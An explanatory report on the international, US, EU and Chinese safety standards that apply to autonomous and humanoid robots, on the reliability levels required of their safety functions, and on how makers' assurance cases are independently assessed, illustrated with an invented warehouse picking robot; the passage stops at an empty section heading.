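# Safety standards for autonomous robots and the independent assessment of their makers' assurance cases

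## Safety functions, assurance cases and independent assessment in outline

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements. A robot that works among people can injure them, so the company that makes it has to convince buyers, and often the authorities, that it has reduced the danger to an acceptable level. Engineers have an established way of doing this for machines in general, based on published safety standards. The committees that wrote those standards mostly had in mind machines whose behaviour an engineer can specify in advance, such as one whose motor stops when its cover opens. Many newer robots learn part of their behaviour from data, and nobody can specify that part in the same way.

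Anyone who makes, buys or regulates an autonomous robot has to ask which rules apply to it, which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and what an independent assessment adds to the maker's own argument that the robot is safe.

### A robot that picks boxes

An invented warehouse robot can illustrate the vocabulary. It has a wheeled base and a long arm with a gripper. It drives along the aisles, takes boxes off the shelves and puts them on a conveyor, while workers walk past it and restock the same shelves by hand. A vision and motion model turns camera images into commands for the wheels and the arm. The maker trained this model on recordings of picking, so it is a learned component, meaning a part of the robot's software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote. The rest of the software, such as the code that manages the battery, is conventional.

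The maker can sensibly claim only that such a robot is safe under certain operating conditions, meaning the places, people, tasks and environment that the claim covers. Here these might be dry indoor aisles, boxes of up to 20 kilograms, and adults who have had an hour's training. Setting such limits is the first step of the method in *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the basic international standard for machine design. The limits must also cover predictable misuse. If workers will obviously reach past the arm to grab a box that it has dropped, the designer must plan for that, even though the manual forbids it.

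ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft of the next edition, adds that the limits of a machine that uses AI can include the type of data used to train it. If everyone in the warehouse robot's training recordings stood upright, the maker has weak grounds for any claim about a worker who kneels at the bottom shelf.

### From hazard to safety function

ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A robot's swinging arm is a hazard, and so is a box that could slip from its gripper. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a gripper that brushes someone's sleeve every week may pose less risk than an arm that could strike a head once in ten years. The probability of harm depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether a person could get out of the way in time.

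ISO tells designers to assume that a hazard without any protection will eventually lead to harm, and in the draft it warns them not to treat an absence of accidents as a sign of low risk. The warning matters more for a new kind of robot, which has hardly any operating record.

Once designers know the risks, they address them in a fixed order. They first remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, for instance with a lighter and slower arm, or a layout in which robot and workers never share an aisle. They then guard against what remains with a fence or with sensors that stop the robot. Last, they warn people about any risk still left, in the manual, in training or with signs on the machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machinery law that applies from January 2027, makes this order compulsory.

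The order reflects experience. ISO explains in the draft that protection built into a machine's design tends to keep working, whereas even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and people do not always follow instructions. Warehouse workers who are behind schedule, for example, have a reason to tape over a sensor that keeps stopping the robot. ISO also wants designers to estimate how tempted people will be to defeat a safeguard, and lists slowed production as one cause of that temptation.

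If the box-picking robot's arm were too weak to hurt anybody, it would probably be too weak to lift the boxes, and a fence would shut out the workers who use the same shelves. Much of the safety therefore has to come from the robot detecting a person and stopping. This is a safety function, which is a specific action of a machine that reduces a risk and whose failure would raise that risk.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), which writes standards for electrical technology, gives the example of an electric motor. A heat sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat can protect against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to anything. Similarly,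 a robot's ability to stop for a pedestrian is part of its functional safety, but padding on its arm is not.

To specify a safety function, engineers decide what it must do and how reliably it must do it. The IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis determines that when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. The risk assessment determines the required reliability, which depends on how bad the injury could be (a bruise, or the loss of a hand) and how often people lift the cover. Engineers state this reliability as either a performance level (PL), from a to e, or a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, of which machinery uses 1 to 3. The IEC assigns SIL 2 to the safety function in this example.

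The warehouse robot's maker might specify that when a person comes within two metres, the wheels and the arm must stop within half a second. The required reliability then applies to every part involved, from the sensor through the computer and the wiring to the brakes. If the maker relies on the learned model to detect the person, the requirement covers that model too, and the maker must somehow show that it is reliable enough.

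Electronic safety systems were hard to assure even before anyone used learned components. IEC conceded in 2004 that they are usually too complex for engineers to identify every possible failure or test every possible behaviour. Its general functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, therefore calls for a disciplined process at every stage of a system's life, from concept to disposal, with more rigorous techniques at higher safety integrity levels. That process starts from a written specification, but the maker of the warehouse robot trained a model because nobody knows how to specify, pixel by pixel, what a person looks like. ISO has begun to address AI in its draft, but only briefly. The draft lists unintended "self-evolving behaviour" as a possible cause of malfunction, alongside software errors and power failures.

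### Who writes the standards, and when they bind

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Technical committees write the drafts, the national bodies vote on them, and a draft becomes an international standard if at least 75% of the votes cast are in favour. IEC works alongside ISO on electrical matters. Much of the work starts at national level. In Britain, a committee of BSI, the national standards body, prepares the country's input on IEC 61508, and industry groups nominate people to the committee. One of those groups, The 61508 Association, expects the third edition of the standard in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Until then the second edition, from 2010, is current.

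ISO sorts machine standards into three types by how much they cover. Type A standards, such as ISO 12100, cover basic concepts for all machinery. Type B standards cover a single aspect or safeguard that many machines share, such as safety distances or two-hand controls. Type C standards cover one kind of machine in detail, and they include the standards for particular kinds of robot. A type C standard is thus a domain standard, meaning a standard or rule for one kind of machine or one field of use. If it differs from a type A or type B standard, ISO gives it precedence. IEC 61508 is a similarly general standard for electronic safety systems. According to IEC (2010), one of its purposes is to let engineers develop such systems where no product or sector standard exists.

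None of this is law. ISO's guidance to the people who draft its standards says that the standards are voluntary and that legislation always takes precedence over them (ISO, 2019). A standard becomes binding on a maker when someone with power over the maker adopts it, and Standards New Zealand's *Regulations and standards* describes the usual routes. Legislators can make a standard mandatory by citing it, or they can cite it as one acceptable way to meet a legal requirement, which leaves the maker free to satisfy the same criteria another way. A government agency can also write the standard into a contract with a supplier.

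Some US federal regulations incorporate ISO standards by reference. *ISO IBR Standards*, a list from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), includes ISO 13485 on quality management for medical devices. Private buyers can also require a standard by contract. If a warehouse operator's purchase contract names a robot standard, supplying a robot that falls short of it is a breach, whatever the law requires. A large customer may not need the clause, since it can refuse to buy robots that don't meet the standard.

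The European Union relies heavily on the second route, through harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Harmonised standards* describes how the Commission asks one of three recognised European bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to develop a standard in support of an EU law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a maker who doesn't use it has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

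The presumption covers only what the standard covers. *Presumption of conformity*, by KAN, a German body that monitors standards for their effect on safety at work, cautions that a reference in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect. If a harmonised standard dealt thoroughly with the warehouse robot's brakes but contained nothing on learned vision, the maker could rely on it for the brakes but would have to build its own argument for the vision model.

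Other standards cover a technology in every field where people use it. ISO/IEC 42001, which CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* proposes to adopt in Europe, covers how an organisation manages AI. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them, so it covers a bank with a chatbot as well as a maker of robots that use AI. A generic assurance profile is a list of assurance requirements for AI or autonomous systems in general. The warehouse robot's maker may well face such a profile and a robot standard at once. ISO's precedence rule for type C standards does not settle a conflict between them, because it ranks only machine-safety standards against each other.

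### The maker's argument and the outsider's judgement

An assurance case, often called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance case*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, adds that the case must be auditable and state its assumptions explicitly. For the warehouse robot, the top claim might be that the robot poses an acceptable risk to workers under the stated operating conditions. Narrower claims support it, for example that the robot stops in time for anyone who steps into its path. These claims rest on evidence such as brake tests, failure analyses, and trials with people in different postures and clothing. The analyses, test results, records and documents together make up the evidence bundle. One assumption might be that the floor stays dry, since a wet floor would lengthen every stopping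 distance. A case can have all these parts and still be a poor argument. The 2011 edition of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, a standard on assurance cases, specifies which parts must exist and how they connect, but expressly sets no requirements for the quality of their contents.

An independent assessment is a judgement of a system's safety by people who did not design it and do not answer to those who did. The assessors can work for the same organisation as the designers. A safety department that reports to a different director could assess the warehouse robot, for example, but the design team's own manager could not. Independence comes in degrees, and the first edition of IEC 61508 already included a table of the minimum degree required of people who carry out a functional safety assessment. The most independent assessors are notified bodies, outside organisations that an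 EU member state has authorised to assess products under an EU product law. EU machinery law requires them only for some machines. All assessors examine the maker's claims and the evidence for them. They might ask why no test subject was kneeling, or whether two metres leaves enough room when the arm is at full stretch with a heavy box. Even if they approve the robot, the manufacturer who draws up the declaration of conformity remains responsible for its compliance under EU machinery law.

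## Which safety standard covers which robot

Which safety standard covers a robot depends mainly on where it works and who can get near it, and less on its shape. The same arm can fall under one standard in a car factory, another in an operating theatre and a third in a hotel lobby.

### Industrial arms

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, which in practice are mostly arms in factories. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it. Part 2 covers the robot after an integrator, the company that installs it, has added a gripper, sensors or a fence and set it up for a task. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 1 that it split the standard because the hazards vary with the use. For example, an arm that stacks cushions becomes far more dangerous when fitted with a blade.

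Both parts of ISO 10218 came out in February 2025 and replaced editions from 2011. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). By ANSI's count, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223. Some of the added text states functional-safety requirements that the older editions only implied. ISO also sorted robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements and added a test of the maximum force that a robot in the less powerful class can exert. The standard now covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, since an intruder who can raise a robot's speed limit can hurt people.

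The new edition also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only a whole application can be collaborative. Part 1 contains three techniques for such applications. In hand-guided control, a worker leads the arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but too gently to cause serious harm. The box-picking robot that stops when someone comes within two metres uses a simple form of speed and separation monitoring.

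Many robots fall outside ISO 10218 altogether. The committee wrote it for industrial environments, meaning workplaces that shut out the public and admit only working adults. For Part 2, ISO (2025) lists the excluded uses:

- medical uses, healthcare and prosthetics
- consumer products, and service robots that the public can approach
- military uses and law enforcement
- underwater, airborne and space robots
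- machines that lift or carry people, and general lifting machines such as cranes and forklifts

Laboratory automation does not count as medical, so an arm that sorts blood samples in a laboratory can still come under the standard. Even for robots within its scope, Part 2 does not cover some hazards, including explosive atmospheres, molten metal, and the movement of a robot mounted on a truck or other mobile platform. The scope of Part 1 excludes robots built before its publication (ISO, 2025).

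The American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a US trade association. It adopts the two ISO parts and adds a third part for users, the companies that run the robots. ANSI dates its publication to October 2025.

Part 1 has a clause on cybersecurity, but none of its clause or annex headings mention machine learning or AI. A learned component that performs a safety function would still have to meet Part 1's general requirements for safety functions, such as those on performance and fault detection.

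### Driverless trucks and mobile robots

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which carry loads around a site. ISO (2023) includes the "automated guided vehicle", the "autonomous mobile robot" and the "tunnel tugger" among its examples. The standard also covers trucks that carry riders or have a manual mode. According to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, it excludes trucks that only follow rails and trucks that someone steers by remote control. The 2023 edition is current, but ISO (2023) marked it for revision in December 2023.

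The United States has a separate series for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/A3 R15.08. Part 1 is for manufacturers, Part 2 for those who adapt and install the robots, and Part 3 for users. "Industrial" here includes warehouses, laboratories and distribution centres. The manufacturer has to document a "specified operating environment" in which the robot's risk is acceptable, which is close to what this field calls operating conditions. ANSI says the series is mainly for structured or semi-structured workplaces, where the people around the robot are trained.

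A3 reaffirmed Part 1 in 2026 with no technical changes, so manufacturers still work from the 2020 text, which is older than most of the learned models now going into robots. Part 3 first appeared in April 2026, and one of its concerns is managing changes to the robot and its surroundings (A3, 2026). A warehouse that moved its shelving, for example, would have to reassess whether the robot was still safe there.

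ISO has no equivalent of R15.08 yet. Its planned standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, is still at the early working-draft stage. Its scope excludes industrial trucks covered by ISO 3691-4. Since ISO 3691-4 already lists autonomous mobile robots as a kind of truck, makers may find it hard to tell which of the two standards applies to their product.

### Two standards for one warehouse robot

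ISO 10218 applies to the box-picking robot because it has an arm, even though the arm is mounted on wheels. Akshay Chalana, in a comment under The Robot Report's article, quotes the new edition's definition of an industrial robot, whose manipulator can be "either fixed in place or fixed to a mobile platform". Part 2 of the standard does not cover the hazards of mobility. For those, the maker has to use ISO 3691-4, which treats the wheeled base as a driverless truck. The corresponding American standards are R15.06 and R15.08. ANSI sells both in a package for industrial mobile robots, along with ISO 3691-4 and an older American standard for driverless vehicles.

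A robot whose arm meets one standard and whose base meets the other may still be unsafe, because some hazards arise only from the combination. Suppose the base drives at 1.5 metres per second, the arm reaches forward at 1 metre per second, and a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot reacts when the worker is two metres away and takes half a second to stop. In the worst case, it stays at full speed for that half second. The gap then closes by 1.55 metres if only the base is moving and by 1.3 metres if only the arm is moving, so the robot stops before it reaches the worker. If both are moving, they close 2.05 metres, and the gripper hits the worker.

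Whether these standards apply also depends on the operating conditions. If the warehouse let customers into the aisles to collect their orders, it would no longer be an industrial environment, and ISO 10218 would not cover the arm, even with the robot unchanged.

### Service robots

ISO 13482 covers robots that deal with the public. The current edition, from 2014, applies to what it calls personal care robots. Its replacement will apply to service robots in general, for personal and commercial use, so it could include a hotel delivery robot as well as a robot that helps in someone's home. ISO says the new text covers the conditions for physical contact between robots and people, and does not apply to industrial or medical robots.

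The revision has been slow. *Robotics*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the project to November 2021 and a published draft to August 2024. By mid-2026 the final draft was in ISO's approval phase. Until the new edition appears, makers of commercial service robots have a standard whose title refers to a different kind of product.

ISO is also drafting a type B standard, ISO 25874, with safety requirements that service and industrial robots would share. It was a working draft in April 2026.

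### Hospitals, farms, mines and roads

Some fields have their own committees and standards. IEC 80601-2-77, from 2019, covers robotically assisted surgical equipment, in which a surgeon typically steers the instruments from a console. It supplements IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. ISO 18497, in four parts since 2024, covers partly or fully autonomous farm machinery and includes design principles for obstacle detection and for the zones where the machines work. ISO 17757, from 2019, covers autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining, such as driverless haul trucks. Mine operators can keep most people out of the area where those trucks run, unlike warehouse operators with workers in every aisle.

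For road vehicles, ISO 26262 (2018) deals with hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, for instance when a camera works as designed but the software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. Errors in learned perception are often of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Driverless cars also have UL 4600, an American standard for the safety case.

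None of these standards applies to a warehouse robot, but its maker has the same problem with its vision model as a carmaker does and might reasonably use the same methods.

| Kind of robot | Standard | Edition or status | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial arms | ISO 10218-1 and -2; ANSI/A3 R15.06 in the US | 2025 | No public access; no medical, household or military use; mobility hazards left out |
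| Driverless trucks | ISO 3691-4 | 2023, due for revision | No rail-guided or remote-controlled trucks |
| Industrial mobile robots (US) | ANSI/A3 R15.08, three parts | 2020 (reaffirmed 2026), 2023, 2026 | Mainly for workplaces with trained people |
| Service robots | ISO 13482 | 2014; revision in final approval by mid-2026 | No industrial or medical robots |
| Surgical robots | IEC 80601-2-77 | 2019 | Surgical equipment only |
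| Farm machines | ISO 18497-1 to -4 | 2024 | Agriculture only |
| Earth-moving and mining machines | ISO 17757 | 2019 | Earth-moving and mining only |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | 2018, 2022, 2024 | Road vehicles only |
| Balancing robots in industry, including humanoids | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Unpublished; no homes or public places |

Only one of the published documents in the table, ISO/PAS 8800, has AI as its declared subject.

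### Why humanoids fit none of them

Engineers design most machines so that a simple action puts them in a safe state, a condition in which they can no longer hurt anyone. For most robots that action is cutting the power. When the power is cut, brakes lock the joints of an industrial arm. The brakes of a driverless truck must also engage when the power supply fails, according to ANSI's summary of ISO 3691-4. The practice is so common that IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows only two kinds of emergency stop. Either the control system cuts the power at once, or it brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power.

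A two-legged robot needs its motors running to stay upright, because its weight sits high above two small feet and its controller has to keep correcting its balance. If the power is cut and the joints can move freely, the knees fold. If brakes lock the joints, the robot may stay up if both feet are flat on the floor, but it will topple if it is stopped in mid-stride.

The speed of the fall can be roughly estimated by treating the stiffened robot as a pole that pivots at the floor, with its mass concentrated at height *h*. Once it is falling, its lean multiplies by about 2.7 every √(*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 metres, that interval is 0.3 seconds, and a robot that starts at rest with a lean of one degree reaches 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases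 about 470 joules, as much as a 48-kilogram weight dropped from one metre.

A safety function stops a robot because a person has come close, so a humanoid that responded by cutting its own power would be most likely to fall when a person was close enough to be hit. Instead, the robot can keep its power on and stand still, or kneel or sit before the power is cut. But then the safe state depends on the balance controller, its sensors and the battery, so all of them become part of the safety function and must meet its reliability requirement. If the robot learned to balance by training, the safety function includes a learned component.

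No published standard covers the risk of an actively balancing robot falling. According to a proposal for a new standard, which BSI posted for comment, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that have to balance actively, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces. In the same comment on the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, Chalana thought that a humanoid in a factory could count as an industrial robot under that standard. On that reading, its maker would have a standard for the arms but none for the risk of falling.

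### ISO 25785-1

The proposal became ISO 25785-1, which ISO approved as a project in May 2025. Carole Franklin, A3's director of standards development, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. They had 36 months and were aiming to publish around May 2028. Franklin called that fast for a standard; the revision of ISO 10218 took eight years.

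Franklin said that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, since designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. The committee therefore based its definition on behaviour. ISO applies the draft to industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots, and wheeled ones that balance like a Segway. The draft does not cover the box-picking robot, because its wide wheeled base stays upright when switched off.

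The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots that people ride or wear, robots under continuous human control, and hazards from freezers, explosive atmospheres and molten metal. A separate second part will cover installing these robots in particular applications. For a humanoid in somebody's home, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), conformity depends on the robot's actual use, so one humanoid model can come under different rules on a production line and in a service role.

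By mid-2026 ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, open to comments from the committee's members, and still had to go through the wider ballots. European adoption began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, and the European version could later become a harmonised standard. That version will come too late for the EU's new machinery regulation, which starts to apply on 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique, summarising a guide for Robot Magazine, reported in September 2026 that ISO had published none of the five texts it was preparing on humanoid and legged robots. Makers can still sell humanoids in Europe, but without a standard to cite, they have to make their own argument that the robots walk safely.

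ISO has also set up a working group on datasets for humanoid robots, which Franklin expects to open a discussion of data criteria for safety and reliability. If it does, it would be one of the few places in robot standards that deal directly with learned components. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reported a new international standard for testing how well walking robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles.

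Manufacturers do not plan to wait for the standard, which is due in May 2028 at the earliest. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reported in October that humanoids would leave their safety cages within 18 months, by April 2028, and named Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X among the companies with large advance orders. Research is not making up for the missing standard either. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

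### China's humanoid standards

China has moved faster than ISO and with a broader scope. In February 2026 a technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a plan for a family of standards, which TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) calls the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 edition). The plan has six parts, one of them on safety and ethics, and more than 120 research institutions, companies and users worked on it, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). The part on computing covers the full data life cycle and the training and deployment of models, so the plan includes learned components from the start.

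A draft guideline followed in August. In it, the ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, on topics from capability grading to safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Public comment closed on 23 September.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots came out in October and take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements and the sixth covers platforms for testing humanoids in simulation, according to Sina's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). One of the five, on how robots perceive their surroundings, is numbered GB/T 48317.2-2026 (Gasgoo, *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots*, 2026). The "T" in a Chinese standard's number marks it as recommended, so these standards are voluntary.

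Most of their published figures concern performance. In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), E Lei, whose centre led the drafting of the part on motion control, described several of these figures as minimum requirements. A humanoid must walk at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground without a load. Using one arm, it must succeed in picking up rigid objects at least 90% of the time and soft or fragile ones at least 85% of the time. It must also extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy and update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second.

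These figures are reasonable minimums for a robot doing useful work, but they would be alarmingly low for a safety function. A robot with 95% accuracy could make one mistake in every twenty judgements, and a safety function that missed one person in twenty would be useless.

The recommended top speed near people is plainly a safety limit. It is 0.5 metres per second, about half of an adult's strolling pace. A slower robot gives people more time to get out of the way and needs less room to stop. The limit does little to reduce the danger of a fall, though. A 60-kilogram humanoid walking at that speed has about 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, but it releases about 470 joules if it falls over.

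China therefore has no mandatory standard written for humanoids. In early December 2026, MIIT said it would seek comment on a proposal to write one on ethics. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) lists proposed rules that would require robots to identify themselves as robots whenever they are on, carry a tamper-proof identifier, and not encourage emotional dependence. The list does not cover falls or emergency stops. According to the same report, China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and is expected to produce over 100,000 in the whole year.

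## How reliable a robot's safety function must be

Robot standards use reliability scales from two general machinery standards. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels. Makers can choose either standard, and IEC notes that the methods differ but are meant to achieve the same reduction in risk.

### From injury to required level

Designers who use ISO 13849-1 determine a safety function's required performance level by assessing each hazard it addresses. They consider whether the injury would normally heal or would be permanent or fatal, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom and briefly or often or for long periods, and whether avoiding or limiting the harm would be possible or scarcely possible.

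| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slight injury, seldom exposed | PL a | PL b |
| Slight injury, often exposed | PL b | PL c |
| Serious injury, seldom exposed | PL c | PL d |
| Serious injury, often exposed | PL d | PL e |

Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, applies the method to a circular saw whose blade must stop when someone opens the door, and arrives at PL d. The blade could kill, and workers open the door from time to time to clear metal shavings, but they can see the blade and have room to step back.

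The box-picking robot's arm can cause permanent injury when it swings a 20-kilogram box, and if workers pass it ten times an hour, they are often exposed. The required level is therefore PL d if a worker could avoid the arm and PL e if not.

DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists five factors for judging whether a person can avoid the danger. Any one of three can rule out avoidance: the danger arises too fast, there is no space to escape, or the person cannot perceive it. The other two, unskilled users and complicated operation, count only alongside other unfavourable factors. A worker walking towards the robot down a wide aisle can probably step aside, which gives PL d, but a worker kneeling at the bottom shelf with his back to the arm cannot see it coming, which gives PL e. PL e allows a tenth as many failures as PL d, so the required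 reliability depends heavily on which worker the designer has in mind. ISO concedes that any method of estimating risk will give varying results, because the criteria are subjective.

Designers can also lower the required level by one step if they can show that the hazardous event is unlikely. According to DGUV, they must justify and document that decision, and the 2023 edition no longer explains how to estimate the likelihood.

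IEC 62061 uses a points system instead. Designers score the severity of the injury from 1 to 4, then add up separate scores for exposure, the probability of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding harm. The warehouse robot would score 4 for severity and 5 for exposure. If the hazardous event is "possible" (3 points), the required level again depends on whether a worker could avoid harm. If the worker probably could (1 point), the sum is 9 and the robot needs SIL 2. If the worker only rarely could (3 points), the sum is 11 and it needs SIL 3.

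### What the levels mean in hours

A dangerous failure is one that prevents a safety function from working when someone needs it, or makes it less likely to work (BSI, 2023). A fault that makes the robot stop for no reason is a nuisance but not dangerous in this sense. Both standards measure reliability by the average number of dangerous failures per hour. The figures are so small that they are easier to read per million hours.

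| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Safety integrity level | Non-stop running per failure, at the upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PL a | 10 to under 100 | none | 1 year |
| PL b | 3 to under 10 | SIL 1 | 11 years |
| PL c | 1 to under 3 | SIL 1 | 38 years |
| PL d | 0.1 to under 1 | SIL 2 | 114 years |
| PL e | 0.01 to under 0.1 | SIL 3 | 1,140 years |

PL d therefore means that the chance of a dangerous failure in any given hour is at least one in ten million and less than one in a million. Such a failure is very rare for a single robot, but if a maker has sold 1,000 robots that each run for 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 5 million hours, and PL d allows almost five dangerous failures a year. A failure injures somebody only if a person comes close before anyone notices the fault.

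Since the limit covers the whole chain from sensor to brakes, engineers add up the failure rates of its parts. If the scanner has 0.2 dangerous failures per million hours, the controller 0.1 and the brakes 0.3, the total is 0.6, which meets PL d. When the rates are unknown, the function can be rated no higher than its weakest part. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the example of a stop that depends on a robot arm at PL b and a gripper at PL c, which together can be rated PL b at most.

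### Default levels for robots

The maker of the warehouse robot doesn't have to settle the question of avoidance from scratch. ISO offers the method in ISO 13849-1 for cases where no type C standard specifies a level, and ISO 10218-2 now specifies levels for industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes an annex that lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and gives each a default level.

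- The emergency stop needs PL c or SIL 1.
- The protective stop, which a sensor or other protective device triggers, needs PL d or SIL 2.
- The enabling function, which stops the robot when a worker lets go of a hand-held switch, needs PL d or SIL 2.
- The reduced-speed function, which holds the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less, needs PL d or SIL 2.

The emergency stop has the lowest level because designers cannot treat it as the main protection. It works only if someone sees the danger and reaches the button in time. The protective stop has to work without anyone's help, and the box-picking robot relies on it when a worker walks up.

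Designers can depart from a default if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment, for which ISO 10218-2 contains instructions. Before 2025 they had less choice, since PL d applied to all safety functions. In September 2026 the European Commission published references to both parts of ISO 10218 in the Official Journal, which made them harmonised standards under the EU's outgoing Machinery Directive.

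Part 1 makes a similar distinction between its two classes of robot. It requires PL b or SIL 1 for Class I and PL d or SIL 2 for Class II, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. A Class I robot has moving parts of 10 kilograms or less, moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second and pushes with no more than 50 newtons. Its construction must impose these limits, so a powerful robot with a software speed limit does not qualify. If the base moves, its mass counts too. Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II, as the box-picking robot certainly does.

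Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the committee, says in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few safety functions and the 2025 edition requires more than 20.

### Self-diagnosis and redundancy

If a robot's stopping function is a single chain of sensor, computer and brake that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, it has 3.8 dangerous failures per million hours. That rate corresponds to PL b, but the robot needs PL d. Engineers can buy better parts, but they usually improve reliability more by making the chain test itself or by adding a second chain.

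Self-diagnosis turns a dangerous failure into a harmless one, because the robot stops as soon as it finds the fault. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous faults, 0.38 per million hours go undetected, which is within PL d. The tests have to find the fault before a person needs the function. DGUV explains that, for a single chain, the tests must run at least 100 times as often as people trigger the function, or run when it is triggered and finish in time to prevent the harm. With ten encounters an hour, the robot would have to test itself 1,000 times an hour, or every 3.6 seconds.

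Redundancy means that a second chain can stop the robot if the first has failed. For two identical chains without self-diagnosis, Lundteigen gives this approximation for the rate of dangerous failures:

((1 − *β*)*λ*)²*T* + *βλ*

Here *λ* is the failure rate of one chain, *T* is the time between inspections that would reveal a failed chain, and *β* is the share of failures that disable both chains at once, such as those caused by a voltage surge. The left-hand term covers both chains failing independently between two inspections, and the right-hand term covers failures with a shared cause. With the same 3.8 failures per million hours, yearly inspections and a *β* of 2%, the two terms come to 0.12 and 0.08 per million hours. The total of 0.20 is about a nineteenth of the rate for one chain. Shared causes account for more than a third of this total, although they cause only 2% of a single chain's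 failures.

ISO 13849-1 sorts these designs into five categories. Categories B and 1 are single chains without tests, category 2 is a single chain with tests, and categories 3 and 4 have two chains that monitor each other. An untested chain can reach at most PL c, and only if it uses "well-tried" components. According to DGUV, complex components cannot count as well-tried, so the computer that runs a vision model does not qualify.

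The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required safety functions at PL d to have two chains or an equivalent tolerance of faults. The 2025 edition also allows a single chain if it has fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, by an engineer from the chipmaker Analog Devices who sat on the committee, describes years of debate over that number. Two chains achieve this rate if each fails dangerously once in 43 years and its tests catch 60% of faults. A single chain can achieve it with one dangerous failure in 62 years and tests that catch 90%. The simple arithmetic above would give that single chain a rate of 0.18, but ISO's tables give a higher rate because the testing equipment can fail too.

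The engineer's employer stands to gain from cheaper electronics in robots, but he has a good argument for the change. Redundancy protects against parts that break at random. He writes that the greater worry in complex technology is systematic failure, meaning a design mistake present from the start. Redundancy doesn't help when both copies contain the same mistake, because they fail together.

### How far away a person must be

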